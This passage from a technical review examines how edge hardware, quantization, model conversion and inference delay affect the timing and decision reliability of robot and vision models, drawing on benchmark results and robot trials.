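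Xu and colleagues recommend fast memory and a fast CPU over a higher arithmetic rate. This makes sense for most VLA models, because each refinement step processes only a few dozen tokens and is memory-bound. But Cosmos-Policy, one of the models Jung and colleagues tested, predicts future camera images along with the actions. Each of its steps processes 7,056 positions and is therefore compute-bound, so a higher arithmetic rate would help.

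### MLPerf benchmarks

Chip makers usually cite MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own hardware under common rules. The suite for edge devices, *MLPerf Inference*, measures how fast a system processes inputs with a trained model. According to MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026), version 6.0 added a test with YOLO, a family of fast object detectors common in robots.

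Results for MLPerf version 6.1 followed in September. Daws (2026), *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*, reports as its main result that a Jetson Thor cut the run time of multi-step agent tasks by a factor of 6.4. This speed-up does not give a latency in milliseconds, and such tasks are a very different load from controlling a robot arm that needs new movements many times a second.

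MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive* is more relevant to machines with deadlines. The computer has to detect objects in flat images, label every pixel of a street scene, or locate objects in three dimensions. In one scenario, the test program sends a new input as soon as the computer has finished the last one. In the other, it sends 100,000 inputs at a constant rate, much as a camera would. The score is the 99.9th-percentile latency, the time within which 99.9% of inferences finish. The network also has to keep at least 99% or 99.9% of its original accuracy, depending on the task, so a company cannot get a faster result by using a much less accurate model.

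MLPerf Automotive tests only perception, using a stored set of 128 or 256 input samples, so it excludes camera exposure, planning and braking. The paper *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) warns against using results from other fields to predict performance in cars, because cars combine more sensors and have tighter latency limits. The same caution presumably applies to using car results to predict the performance of a robot arm.

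MLCommons has a separate suite, MLPerf Tiny, for microcontrollers. It times small tasks such as recognizing a spoken keyword, but not the motor or valve that would respond to the keyword. Companies can also submit energy measurements.

| Benchmark | What it times | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-HWBench (Xu and colleagues) | One inference, in seven stages | Median and 5th to 95th percentiles | Camera, motors, competing programs |
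| Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard | One inference on chips from several makers | One latency per model and chip, with energy and price | Variation between inferences |
| Jung and colleagues | One inference, plus tasks in simulation | Latency, energy, task success | Physical robots |
| MLPerf Automotive (MLCommons) | One perception task | 99.9th percentile | Camera, planning, braking |

### Deadlines and worst-case execution time

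Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it even once counts as a system failure. A deadline is soft if late results are less useful but the system can tolerate some of them. The same robot can have both kinds. For example, a late plan for sorting parcels wastes a moment, but a late stop command can injure someone in front of the robot.

A control loop that runs 20 times a second completes 72,000 cycles an hour, so if it misses 0.1% of its deadlines, it misses 72 an hour, or one every 50 seconds on average. A computer with a 99.9th-percentile latency of exactly 50 ms could miss deadlines at this rate, and its MLPerf Automotive score would be 50 ms. The percentage also doesn't show whether the misses are spread out or consecutive. An arm with a few actions still queued would barely be affected by 72 separate misses, but 72 in a row would leave it without new instructions for 3.6 seconds.

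To guarantee that a program meets a hard deadline, engineers need an upper bound on its worst-case execution time. This is the longest the program could take on a given computer, whatever its input and whatever else the computer is doing. For short control programs on simple processors, engineers can derive the bound from the code and the processor's known timing. This is harder for neural networks on a GPU, partly because GPU makers do not fully document how their chips schedule work.

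*DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) describes the drawbacks of two ways of estimating worst-case times on a GPU. Running one network at a time makes the timing predictable but wastes much of the GPU. Running several together makes their times vary, which leads to overly cautious estimates. The DARIS scheduler, designed for soft deadlines, instead uses the longest recent time for each part of a network. In tests on a desktop GPU given 50% more work than it could handle, high-priority networks missed no deadlines. Low-priority networks missed fewer than 7% of theirs with the method that gave the highest throughput. At 24 inferences a second, a 2% miss rate would mean about 1,700 late results an hour.

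Memory is one source of unpredictable delay. A Jetson's CPU and GPU share it, so a program that copies camera images can slow down a network that is fetching its weights. Networks running on the same GPU also compete for its arithmetic units. Background tasks such as logging can keep the CPU from giving the GPU its next job on time. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed.

Latency can also depend on the input, so timing a model repeatedly on one input can miss this variation. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly gave the token-generating version of MolmoAct2 the same image, the 5th and 95th percentiles of its latency on Thor were within 1% of each other. Across 24 images from one task, the latency varied by 122% of its median, because the number of tokens depends on the scene.

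### GPU partitioning

When several networks must share a GPU, the obvious remedy is to give each its own part. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), Martín, Flich and Hernández first searched for the highest rate at which a network running alone could meet every deadline in three batches of 1,000 inferences. They then started a second copy of the network, gradually raised its workload, and counted how often the first missed a deadline.

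The A100, a data-centre GPU, can divide both its arithmetic units and its memory in hardware. With this division, a medium-sized network produced almost no late results, though a large one still missed some deadlines at high rates. The two Jetson Orin boards in the study lack this feature. They instead offer Green Contexts, which reserve arithmetic units for each program but leave the memory shared.

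Dividing the GPU slows a network down even when the partition works. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the image classifier ConvNeXt Large ran at 33 inferences a second with the whole GPU and 18 with half of it. On this board, the partition also failed to protect the first network, because the two programs had separate arithmetic units but shared a power supply. With both halves busy, the board approached its 20-watt power limit, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum.

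Martín and colleagues repeated the test on an AGX Orin, which can draw up to 50 watts. They gave each network the same number of arithmetic units as before and fixed the clock at the Nano's maximum. Far fewer results came late, and the isolation was almost as good as on the A100. Power is therefore the likely cause of the Nano's problem, although the AGX Orin also has faster memory.

### GPU-resident execution

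Even a neural network with a GPU to itself normally depends on the CPU, which detects a new camera image, starts the GPU's work, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. Linux can interrupt any of these steps. A common precaution is to reserve a CPU core for the job, but *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found that this is not enough.

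Five image classifiers ran on a workstation GPU while other CPU cores did heavy memory and disk work. Each test measured 50,000 cycles. With a reserved core controlling the GPU, the difference between the fastest and slowest cycle was 1 to 2 ms for four of the networks. The fifth, EfficientNet-B0, had a median cycle time of 0.83 ms but a spread of 98 ms because of a rare stall. If such a stall happened once in 50,000 cycles, a 20 Hz control loop would lose about two cycles every 42 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile would not show the stall.

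Sinha and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA, then moved the whole loop onto the GPU. The CPU sets it up and starts it once. From then on, the network card writes sensor data directly into GPU memory, and a small program on the GPU checks for new data, starts the processing and sends out the result. With the same background load, the spread fell to between 0.009 and 0.086 ms.

They also tested a complete chain from a camera to a monitor at 60 images a second. The equipment switched on a light in front of the camera, and a sensor on the monitor detected when the light appeared there. With the CPU in control, the delay averaged 16.2 ms, with a maximum of 18.8 ms and a spread of 4.83 ms. With the GPU in control, it averaged 12.8 ms, with a maximum of 13.4 ms and a spread of 0.66 ms.

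With this method, loops on the same GPU still compete for cache and memory. When the researchers went from one loop to five, the slowest cycles became longer for this reason, even though each loop had its own arithmetic units. Most of the tests used workstation GPUs, and the chain ended at a monitor. Connecting motors in the same way is future work. On an IGX Thor, a relative of the Jetson boards, a simple workload ran about as steadily when a CPU core did nothing but wait for the GPU as it did with the new method, so some machines may not need the method.

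### Separate processors in a medical device

The choice of processor can decide whether a device meets its deadline. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the image classifier MobileNetV2 on the GPU and on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The two processors share a chip and its memory, so the experiment did not test separate chips. The time limit was 100 ms, for a device that makes ten predictions a second.

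| Condition | GPU, mean | CPU, mean | CPU, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other load | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% busy | about 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU, memory, Bluetooth and disk load | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

Swami stresses the combined load, under which even the CPU's average inference time exceeded the budget. But with the CPU only 25% busy, more than one inference in a hundred was already late, although the average was 33 ms, comfortably within the budget. The predictions hardly changed under any load, so both versions would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

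As Swami acknowledges, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the processor, because the GPU version also used different software and 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Swami also found that running up to four other networks on the GPU had no effect on latency, which seems to contradict Martín and colleagues. The results probably differ because MobileNetV2 needed the GPU for only about 11 ms out of every 100, too little for interference to show, while Martín and colleagues ran their networks at the highest sustainable rate.

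Putting the critical task on a separate chip, as in the 27-gram drone from *BlankSkip*, isolates it better from other tasks, but a slow vision network can still deliver an obstacle's position too late.

### Heat and clock speed

A chip that overheats lowers its clock speed to protect itself, which is called thermal throttling. None of these experiments measured the effect of throttling on latency. Swami monitored the board and recorded no throttling, while Martín and colleagues attributed their clock drops to power. VLA-HWBench limits the timed runs of each configuration to 90 seconds, which is probably too short for a board in a closed housing to reach its final temperature. Sinha and colleagues require a fixed GPU clock, but a machine can hold that clock only if its cooling is adequate.

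How much a lower GPU clock slows inference depends on the model. If the clock halves, compute-bound work takes about twice as long, so a 40 ms inference could grow to 80 ms and miss a 50 ms deadline. Memory-bound work slows less, as long as the memory keeps its speed. Jung and colleagues found this pattern when they deliberately lowered the GPU clock. Doing so also cut energy use by 24% to 32% on the AGX Orin and by 1% to 4% on Thor. Slowing the memory increased latency and energy use on both boards. These were controlled settings, though, and a hot machine can change its clock in the middle of a task.

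### Why a measured maximum is not a guarantee

The slowest inference in a test is only a lower bound on the worst-case execution time, because a longer test may find a slower one. If *n* inferences all finish in time, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The 3,000 inferences that Martín and colleagues used to confirm each rate can only rule out miss rates above about 0.1%, or about 72 misses an hour in a 20 Hz loop. Showing that such a loop misses fewer than one deadline an hour takes a test of about three hours without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours.

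Even this arithmetic assumes that inferences are independent and that test conditions match operating conditions. Stalls often come in clusters, and a warehouse in August may be hotter than the laboratory. A software update can also change the timing. Adding a safety margin to the measured maximum helps in practice, but the test cannot show how large the margin has to be.

A real bound on execution time requires hardware with timing that engineers can analyse. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents a processor in which each computing core can reach only its own local memory. A separate core moves data in and out on a schedule that the software fixes in advance, using worst-case times for the main memory. Execution time varied very little over 100 runs of a large matrix multiplication.

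The prototype is slow. Its best version, which has eight cores, takes about 7.3 seconds to multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices at the 100 MHz used in the tests. It runs on a reprogrammable chip, and a purpose-built chip would be faster. The fixed schedule also works only if the flow of data does not depend on the input. An ordinary image classifier meets this condition, but a VLA model that generates more tokens for some scenes than for others does not.

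## Offline tests of compressed and converted models

Compression makes a model smaller, and conversion turns it into a program for a particular chip. Both change the model's calculations, so the version on the device differs slightly from the trained original. An offline test can run the two versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

### Quantization

A trained model usually stores each weight as a 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point number. Quantization replaces these numbers with small integers that share a scale. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers software for phones and small boards, gives the formula

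real value = (integer − zero point) × scale

For weights, the zero point is 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127. Engineers call this symmetric quantization.

Suppose the weights in a layer lie between −1.27 and 1.27. The scale is then 1.27/127 = 0.01. A weight of 0.347 is 34.7 steps from zero, which rounds to 35, so the model uses 0.35. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, and the scale is 1.27/7, or about 0.181. The same weight is 1.91 steps from zero, which rounds to 2, so it becomes about 0.363. The error grows from 0.003 to 0.016, and any weight within 0.09 of zero becomes zero.

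The model's intermediate results, called activations, also need a scale, but their range depends on the input. Developers therefore run the model on perhaps a hundred to a few hundred sample inputs, called calibration data, and record the range in each layer. One unusual image can make the rounding much coarser. If it produces an activation of 12.7 where the others stay below 1.27, the step grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.347 is rounded to 0.3 instead of 0.35. If the samples produce only small activations, the software cuts off larger values that occur in use.

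*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) compares two tools that quantized the image-processing part of the object detector DETR to 8 bits. One tool set each quantization range by the largest activation, and the detector's accuracy score fell by 37%. The other smoothed the ranges over the samples, and the score did not fall, although this tool quantized more of the network. Shin attributes the difference to how the tools set the ranges. The two tests also used different numbers of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

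Quantizing a model after training needs no labels and little computing. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. This can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), but it requires the training data and more training.

Using fewer bits does not always make a model faster. In Shin's tests, the image classifier ResNet-50 ran 1.8 times as fast in 8 bits as in 32 bits on a Raspberry Pi 5. On an older ARM processor without special instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, the 8-bit version took 1.65 times as long as the 32-bit version.

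### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero. If a layer has the weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, removing half of them leaves 0.9 and 0.3. Another method, SNIP, multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the model's error responds to it, and removes the weights with the smallest products. A small weight can survive if the error is sensitive to it. Zeros save time only if the software and the chip can skip them. Removing whole channels of a layer leaves a smaller ordinary network that any chip can run faster, but it can remove useful weights along with the rest.

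Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). A training picture may be labelled only "forklift", while the teacher's output for it may be 70% forklift, 25% pallet truck and 5% shelf. The training software usually makes these percentages more even, so that the student also learns which objects look alike. The student has entirely different weights, so it can make mistakes that the teacher never made.

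### Conversion and compilation

*From PyTorch to the NPU* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for converting and testing a model. Developers first run the model in the framework where they trained it, typically PyTorch, and save its outputs as a reference. They then export it to an exchange format such as ONNX, which lists the model's operations and weights. Conversion software replaces operations that the chip doesn't support and fuses some of the others. For example, a convolution, the addition of a constant and a cut-off at zero can become one operation, which avoids writing the intermediate results to memory. A compiler turns the result into a program for a particular chip, and the developers compare its outputs with the reference. A program that NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, builds for one type of GPU does not run on another, so a company whose robots contain three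 types has three programs to test.

Compilation can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. This affects the result because the chip rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips that use 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so their errors are far smaller, but these errors can accumulate because a network adds up millions of products.

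Even building the same model twice on the same computer can change the order. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* explains that TensorRT times several implementations of each operation and picks those that make the whole model fastest. If two are about equally fast, random variation in the timing can decide between them, so the outputs of two builds are typically not bit-identical.

Rounding rules can differ as well. In the 8-bit example, 34.7 becomes 35 if the software rounds to the nearest integer and 34 if it drops the fraction.

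Such differences change a classifier's decision only if they exceed its margin. If "person" scores 0.2 higher than "pillar", the decision changes only if conversion raises the score for "pillar" by at least 0.2 relative to "person".

### Changed decisions at the same accuracy

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured how often conversion changes a model's decision. The study used four image classifiers and a model that judges whether a film review is positive. Rane converted them with four common tools (ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT), following each tool's documentation, and compared every decision with the original model's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences.

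Small differences in preparing the images could have produced false flips. In Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantization did. Rane therefore prepared each input once and gave every program the same numbers. Rane also ran the original model twice as a control and got identical outputs. No decision flipped when Rane changed the batch size, the number of processor threads or the version of PyTorch, or moved the model to a GPU.

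None of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions flipped a decision. For each image classifier, this puts the true flip rate below 0.04% at 95% confidence. Strict conversions exclude the shorter number format that TensorRT may use for multiplications by default, and using that format flipped nine decisions of one network.

By contrast, ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of decisions, or about 320 images, while accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. It corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. In the remaining hundred or so cases, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

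Rane also built 8-bit versions twice with the same tool and settings but separate sets of 256 calibration images. The two versions of ResNet-50 disagreed with each other on 3.44% of inputs, and two LiteRT versions of DeiT, a small transformer, disagreed on 4.16%. Each version disagreed with the original model about as often. Repeating the quantization with new calibration images can therefore change about as many decisions as the first quantization did.

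On ResNet-50 and DeiT, most flips occurred on inputs for which the original model scored its top two classes almost equally. In a typical case, the original gave golden retriever 14% and cocker spaniel 12%, while LiteRT's 8-bit version gave them 12% and 16%. Rane had predicted before the main experiment that small margins would identify the flipped inputs for every 8-bit recipe. The prediction failed for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two networks designed for efficiency. Their accuracy dropped by 2.6 to 84 points, depending on the tool, and the damaged versions also flipped decisions that the original had made confidently. An ordinary accuracy test would catch these failures.

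Rane proposes a quick check for the less obvious failures. Before conversion, the developer selects the 200 images with the smallest margins from a pool of 2,000, then raises an alarm if the converted model changes its decision on any of them. The check caught all 40 image-model conversions that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions, and it raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. The same check with 200 random images caught 38 of the 40. The check detects changes well but does not measure their severity, so a swap between two dog breeds raises the same alarm as a missed pedestrian.

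The percentages may differ on real devices because Rane ran the phone software on desktop processors. The test images also came from only 20 of the classifiers' 1,000 classes. Better-tuned recipes would probably change fewer decisions.

### The same model on different chips

*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared chips from five makers. The researchers assembled 100,000 artificial models from parts of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on random inputs. Nearly 88,000 models ran on all five chips. Outputs differed from those on NVIDIA's chip by more than a small tolerance for 0.2% of models on AMD's chip, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on Apple's.

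Some of these differences were software bugs. On the Apple computer, an operation that adds a border to data overwrote part of the data when the border was very wide. Another operation turned "not a number", which signals a failed calculation, into zero without warning. The chips also handled undefined operations differently. Dividing a positive integer by zero gave 0 on Apple's chip, the largest 32-bit integer on NVIDIA's, and the original number plus one on AMD's.

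Wen and colleagues' 14.1% is a share of models and Rane's 4% is a share of inputs, so the two figures are not comparable. Random combinations of operations probably trigger bugs more often than a finished product does, so Wen and colleagues' study is better evidence that such bugs exist than of how often they would affect a robot.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran 8-bit versions of two image classifiers on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5, whose ARM processors use different instructions for 8-bit arithmetic. Each classifier's outputs were identical to the last bit on both boards for all 500 test images.

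This is possible because adding integers involves no rounding, so the order does not matter as long as the total fits. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products, more than these networks need. Some Intel-type processors instead multiply unsigned by signed 8-bit integers, add the products in pairs in 16 bits, and replace any sum above 32,767 with 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should give 36,900 but gives 32,767. The result then depends on which products the software pairs.

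With 32-bit floating-point numbers, two software back ends on the same Raspberry Pi 5 gave slightly different outputs for each of 1,000 images but always chose the same label. This fits Rane's finding that 32-bit conversion changes no decisions. The 8-bit versions of the two larger networks chose a different label from their 32-bit originals on 8.0% and 6.8% of images, and each network's label changes were the same on both boards.

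Shin's results seem to contradict this. Shin ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file, with the same scales, on several processors. Two ARM processors that used the same integer kernel (the routine that does the arithmetic) agreed on all 1,000 images. Pairs that used different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965 images. One of these pairs consisted of two ARM processors of types that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had found to give identical results. In 32 bits, all pairs agreed on every image.

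The likely explanation is that kernels differ in the step after the sum, when they multiply the exact total by a scale and round it back to 8 bits. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) isolated this step on a single GPU. Replacing one 8-bit kernel in a language model's software changed every text in the comparison, although the integer sums were exact. So 8-bit models give identical outputs if the machines compute exact sums and use the same scales and rounding. The two Raspberry Pis ran the same version of LiteRT and met these conditions. The older ARM processor in Shin's conflicting pair used a different kernel. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had tested that type of processor only with a very small network, and possibly with the same generic kernel on every board.

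A rounding difference also matters more in an 8-bit number than in a 32-bit one. In the worked example, one 8-bit step is 0.01, or about 3% of the weight, while one step in the last digit of a 32-bit number is less than a millionth of its value.

The ARM result does not extend to GPUs and neural accelerators. In *MLVC*, Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026) ran a single 8-bit layer with identical weights and scales on hardware from Apple, Intel and Qualcomm. No two of the GPUs and accelerators gave identical outputs. Some Apple chips imitate 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit floating-point numbers. The researchers were developing a neural video codec, in which the decoder must reproduce some of the encoder's numbers exactly. When they encoded a video with an existing neural codec on an Apple chip and decoded it on an Intel one, the picture was completely corrupted.

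Shin also found that Qualcomm's software accepted the 8-bit ResNet-50 file but ignored the scales in it. The model compiled and ran in about a millisecond per image without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Quantizing the model with Qualcomm's own tool brought the accuracy back to 73.5%.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a company tests an obstacle classifier for a warehouse vehicle on 1,000 images, then quantizes it. The numbers in this example are invented:

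| Images | Number | Errors of the original | Errors of the 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisles | 600 | 20 | 14 |
| Pallets and shelves | 350 | 18 | 14 |
| Partly hidden people | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

Both versions are 96% accurate, but the original misses 4% of the people and the 8-bit version misses 24%. This requires the two to disagree on only 20 images, or 2%, which is less disagreement than Rane measured between two builds of the same model. If the company did its safety tests on the original, it learned little about the version that controls the brakes.

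Neither Rane nor Shin sorted the flips by consequence, and average accuracy cannot rule out that the flips fell on the most dangerous inputs. The obvious remedy is to run the safety tests on the exact program that will control the machine, on the same type of chip, and to repeat them after every new build. Shin likewise recommends validating 8-bit models again on each type of chip. A model that passes these tests may still fail in a closed loop.

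Disagreement between chips is also a problem for vehicles that use two different computers to check each other. If two healthy computers disagree on 4% of images and process 20 a second, they raise a false alarm every 1.25 seconds on average. Ordinary driving scenes may be easier than Shin's test images, which would make false alarms rarer. Designers can also have the system ignore small or brief disagreements, but it may then miss a real fault.

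### Rare classes

A class with few examples hardly affects average accuracy, so compression can make a model worse at recognizing that class without anyone noticing. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. The most common X-ray class had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. The researchers used four pruning methods to remove between 5% and 95% of the weights in two types of network, and repeated each experiment three times.

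Rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their score with less pruning than common classes did, and they lost more at the highest level of pruning. This trend held for all four methods, though individual classes deviated from it. The researchers suspect that a network learns common diseases in several redundant ways and rare ones in only a few. SNIP preserved the rare classes best, while magnitude pruning worked well up to a point and then failed abruptly. The comparison is biased toward SNIP, however, because the networks were trained further after SNIP but not after magnitude pruning.

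Quantization may have a similar effect. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes. Its overall accuracy fell only from 98.51% to 98.46% after quantization, but classes with fewer than 100 training images lost an average of 2.56 points on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, and those with 100 to 199 lost 2.78 points. Several classes had only 7 to 30 test images, so one or two extra errors could change their scores considerably.

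Compression does not always harm rare classes more than common ones. *Deep Learning-Driven Peptide Classification in Biological Nanopores* (2025) reports that pruning reduced average performance over samples and over classes similarly, and concludes that the damage did not depend on the class. With many classes, however, both averages could hide serious damage to one of them.

Checking each class separately requires a rule for telling damage from chance. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned network-intrusion detectors, measures the share of a class's cases that the model labels correctly. A class counts as damaged if this share falls by at least 10 percentage points and by more than twice the usual variation between training runs, in at least three of five runs. The rule needs enough test data in each class, because two more errors in a class with 20 examples lower the share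 by 10 points.

Compression can reduce accuracy on small objects, like rare ones, more than the overall score shows. When Shin quantized the whole DETR detector to 8 bits, its overall score fell by about 43%, but its score for small objects fell by 77% to 85%. This matters for a moving vehicle because a small object in the image may be a distant person.

### Confidence estimates

Many machines use a model's confidence to decide whether to act, slow down or ask for help. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. This sense of calibration is unrelated to the calibration data used in quantization. To measure calibration error, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

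*Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports the calibration error of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. At 16 bits, the model was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 49%. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 at 16 bits to 0.33 at 4 bits because accuracy fell while confidence stayed high. Earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues, summarized in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), found that 4-bit quantization lowers confidence in the correct answer. The two findings are compatible, because a model can become less confident in the correct answer while staying confident in the wrong one it chooses.

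Quantization can also improve calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested models that link images and text. Quantization often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data, but worsened it in those trained on noisier web data. Quantizing the text part was especially harmful, increasing the calibration error by 98%. These results do not show how quantization affects a VLA model's confidence in a robot's movements.

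A confidence threshold chosen for the original model may therefore be wrong for the compressed one. In the small network that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested, the original's average confidence was 42% on the images where the 8-bit version gave a different answer, compared with 83% overall. Ignoring all decisions with confidence below 50% would have removed every one of these differences. But this threshold used the original's confidence, and a device that runs only the 8-bit version would have to use that version's confidence instead.

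Developers can correct the confidence values after quantization, using fresh labelled data. They can also run the model several times on slightly different versions of the input and see whether its answers agree. *Bits or permutations?* found that disagreement between answers when a question's options were reordered was a better warning of errors than the confidence from a single pass. But four passes take up to four times as much computation as one, which may be too slow for a machine that has to react within 50 ms.

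## Robot trials of delay and of where the model runs

In robot trials, researchers run closed-loop tests on real machines and count how often a task succeeds. Several groups have used them to test how much delay a robot tolerates and whether its model should run on board or on a server. Most of their robots handle stationary objects, which makes delay look less harmful than it would be among moving people or vehicles.

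### Blocking execution

The simplest way to use a slow model is blocking execution, in which the robot carries out a chunk of actions and then stands still while the model calculates the next one. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that the company ran its earlier models, including π0, this way because the robot then starts every chunk from rest. The pauses slow the robot down and make it move differently from the demonstrations in its training data, which contain no such pauses.

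Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, give a formula for the resulting speed:

rate = *S* / (*L* + *S* × Δ*t*)

*S* is the number of actions the robot carries out per inference, *L* is the round-trip time from sending the images to receiving the chunk, and Δ*t* is the interval between actions. At 20 actions a second, 25 actions take 1.25 seconds. The robot therefore averages 25/1.36, or 18.4, actions a second with a round trip of 0.11 seconds, and 25/4.90, or 5.1, with a round trip of 3.65 seconds.

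The researchers tested this on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with the small VLA model SmolVLA. The arm had to pick up a cup, carry it to a basket and let go. It made 20 attempts with each of four computers:

| Computer | Round trip | Measured actions per second | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with RTX 5070 GPU | 0.11 s | 17.7 | 15 of 20 |
| Mac Mini M4 | 0.58 s | 12.8 | 12 of 20 |
| Intel i9 processor | 2.16 s | 7.1 | 12 of 20 |
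| Ryzen 7 processor | 3.65 s | 5.0 | 14 of 20 |

The formula predicts the speed well, and a round trip 33 times as long had no clear effect on success. However, all 27 failures happened when the arm released the cup, so the task was not very sensitive to delay. In a better-controlled experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the computer the same and delayed each chunk by up to two seconds before sending it to a two-armed ALOHA robot. The robot succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every delay. This is plausible for blocks on a table, which don't move during the delay.

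A moving object would be a harder test. If somebody shifts the cup just after the camera exposure, the robot waits for the chunk, carries it out, takes a new picture and waits again before it can respond. This takes 2*L* + *S* × Δ*t*, which is 1.5 seconds with the fastest of the four computers and 8.6 seconds with the slowest.

### Longer chunks and older observations

Carrying out more actions per inference raises the average speed, because the robot waits less often. With the slowest computer, going from 25 to 50 actions would raise the rate from 5.1 to 8.1 actions a second, but the later actions would rely on older images.

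Nguyen and colleagues ran SmolVLA on a Jetson Orin Nano to control a simulated robot arm. The model always predicted 50 actions, and the researchers varied how many the arm carried out before it received new images. The arm succeeded in 98% of 50 attempts with 16 actions, 80% with 32, and 38% with all 50. Carrying out one action at a time gave 82%, so getting new images more often did not always help. The 50-action setting had the highest inference speed despite its low success rate, at 109 actions per second of computing time compared with 36 for the 16-action setting.

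In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot*, Minelli, Langella and colleagues (2026) mounted an arm on a four-legged robot and controlled both with the VLA model MolmoAct2, at five actions a second. With chunks of five actions, a new plan replaced the old one before the movement had settled, and the robot moved jerkily. With chunks of fifteen, it kept following commands that no longer matched the camera view. Chunks of ten, or two seconds of movement, worked acceptably. The researchers also rejected a version of the model that reasons about depth, because it was too slow for closed-loop control. They chose these settings by trying them out and do not report success rates.

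### Asynchronous inference and real-time chunking

In asynchronous inference, the model calculates the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This removes the pauses but makes the transition between chunks harder. The old chunk may guide an arm over an obstacle while the new one, calculated from later images, guides it under. Switching abruptly between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the arm into the obstacle.

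Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, propose real-time chunking. The method borrows from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. It treats as fixed the actions that the robot is already certain to carry out, and the model fills in later actions to match them.

For example, π0.5 produces actions in chunks of 50, each covering one second of movement. If a new chunk takes 120 ms to arrive, the robot carries out six more actions from the old chunk in the meantime, so the software sets the first six actions of the new chunk to match them. If the robot has used 25 actions of the old chunk when inference starts, another 19 overlap with the new one. The software pulls these toward the old chunk's values, with a weight that falls from 0.88 for the seventh action to 0.19 for the sixteenth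 and nearly zero for the twenty-fifth. It leaves the last 25 actions unconstrained. The software applies this pull at each of the model's refinement steps, so the model needs no retraining. The extra calculation raises the model's latency from 76 to 97 ms.

The method can handle a delay of up to half the length of a chunk, or 500 ms in this case. The robot must use at least as many actions from each chunk as it carries out during one inference, and enough of the old chunk must remain to cover the next inference.

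Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on two-armed robots that received their actions from a server over a local network. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The researchers also added delays of 100 and 200 ms. They ran each combination of task, method and delay ten times, totaling 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. To measure both speed and success, they divided the share of the task completed by the time it took.

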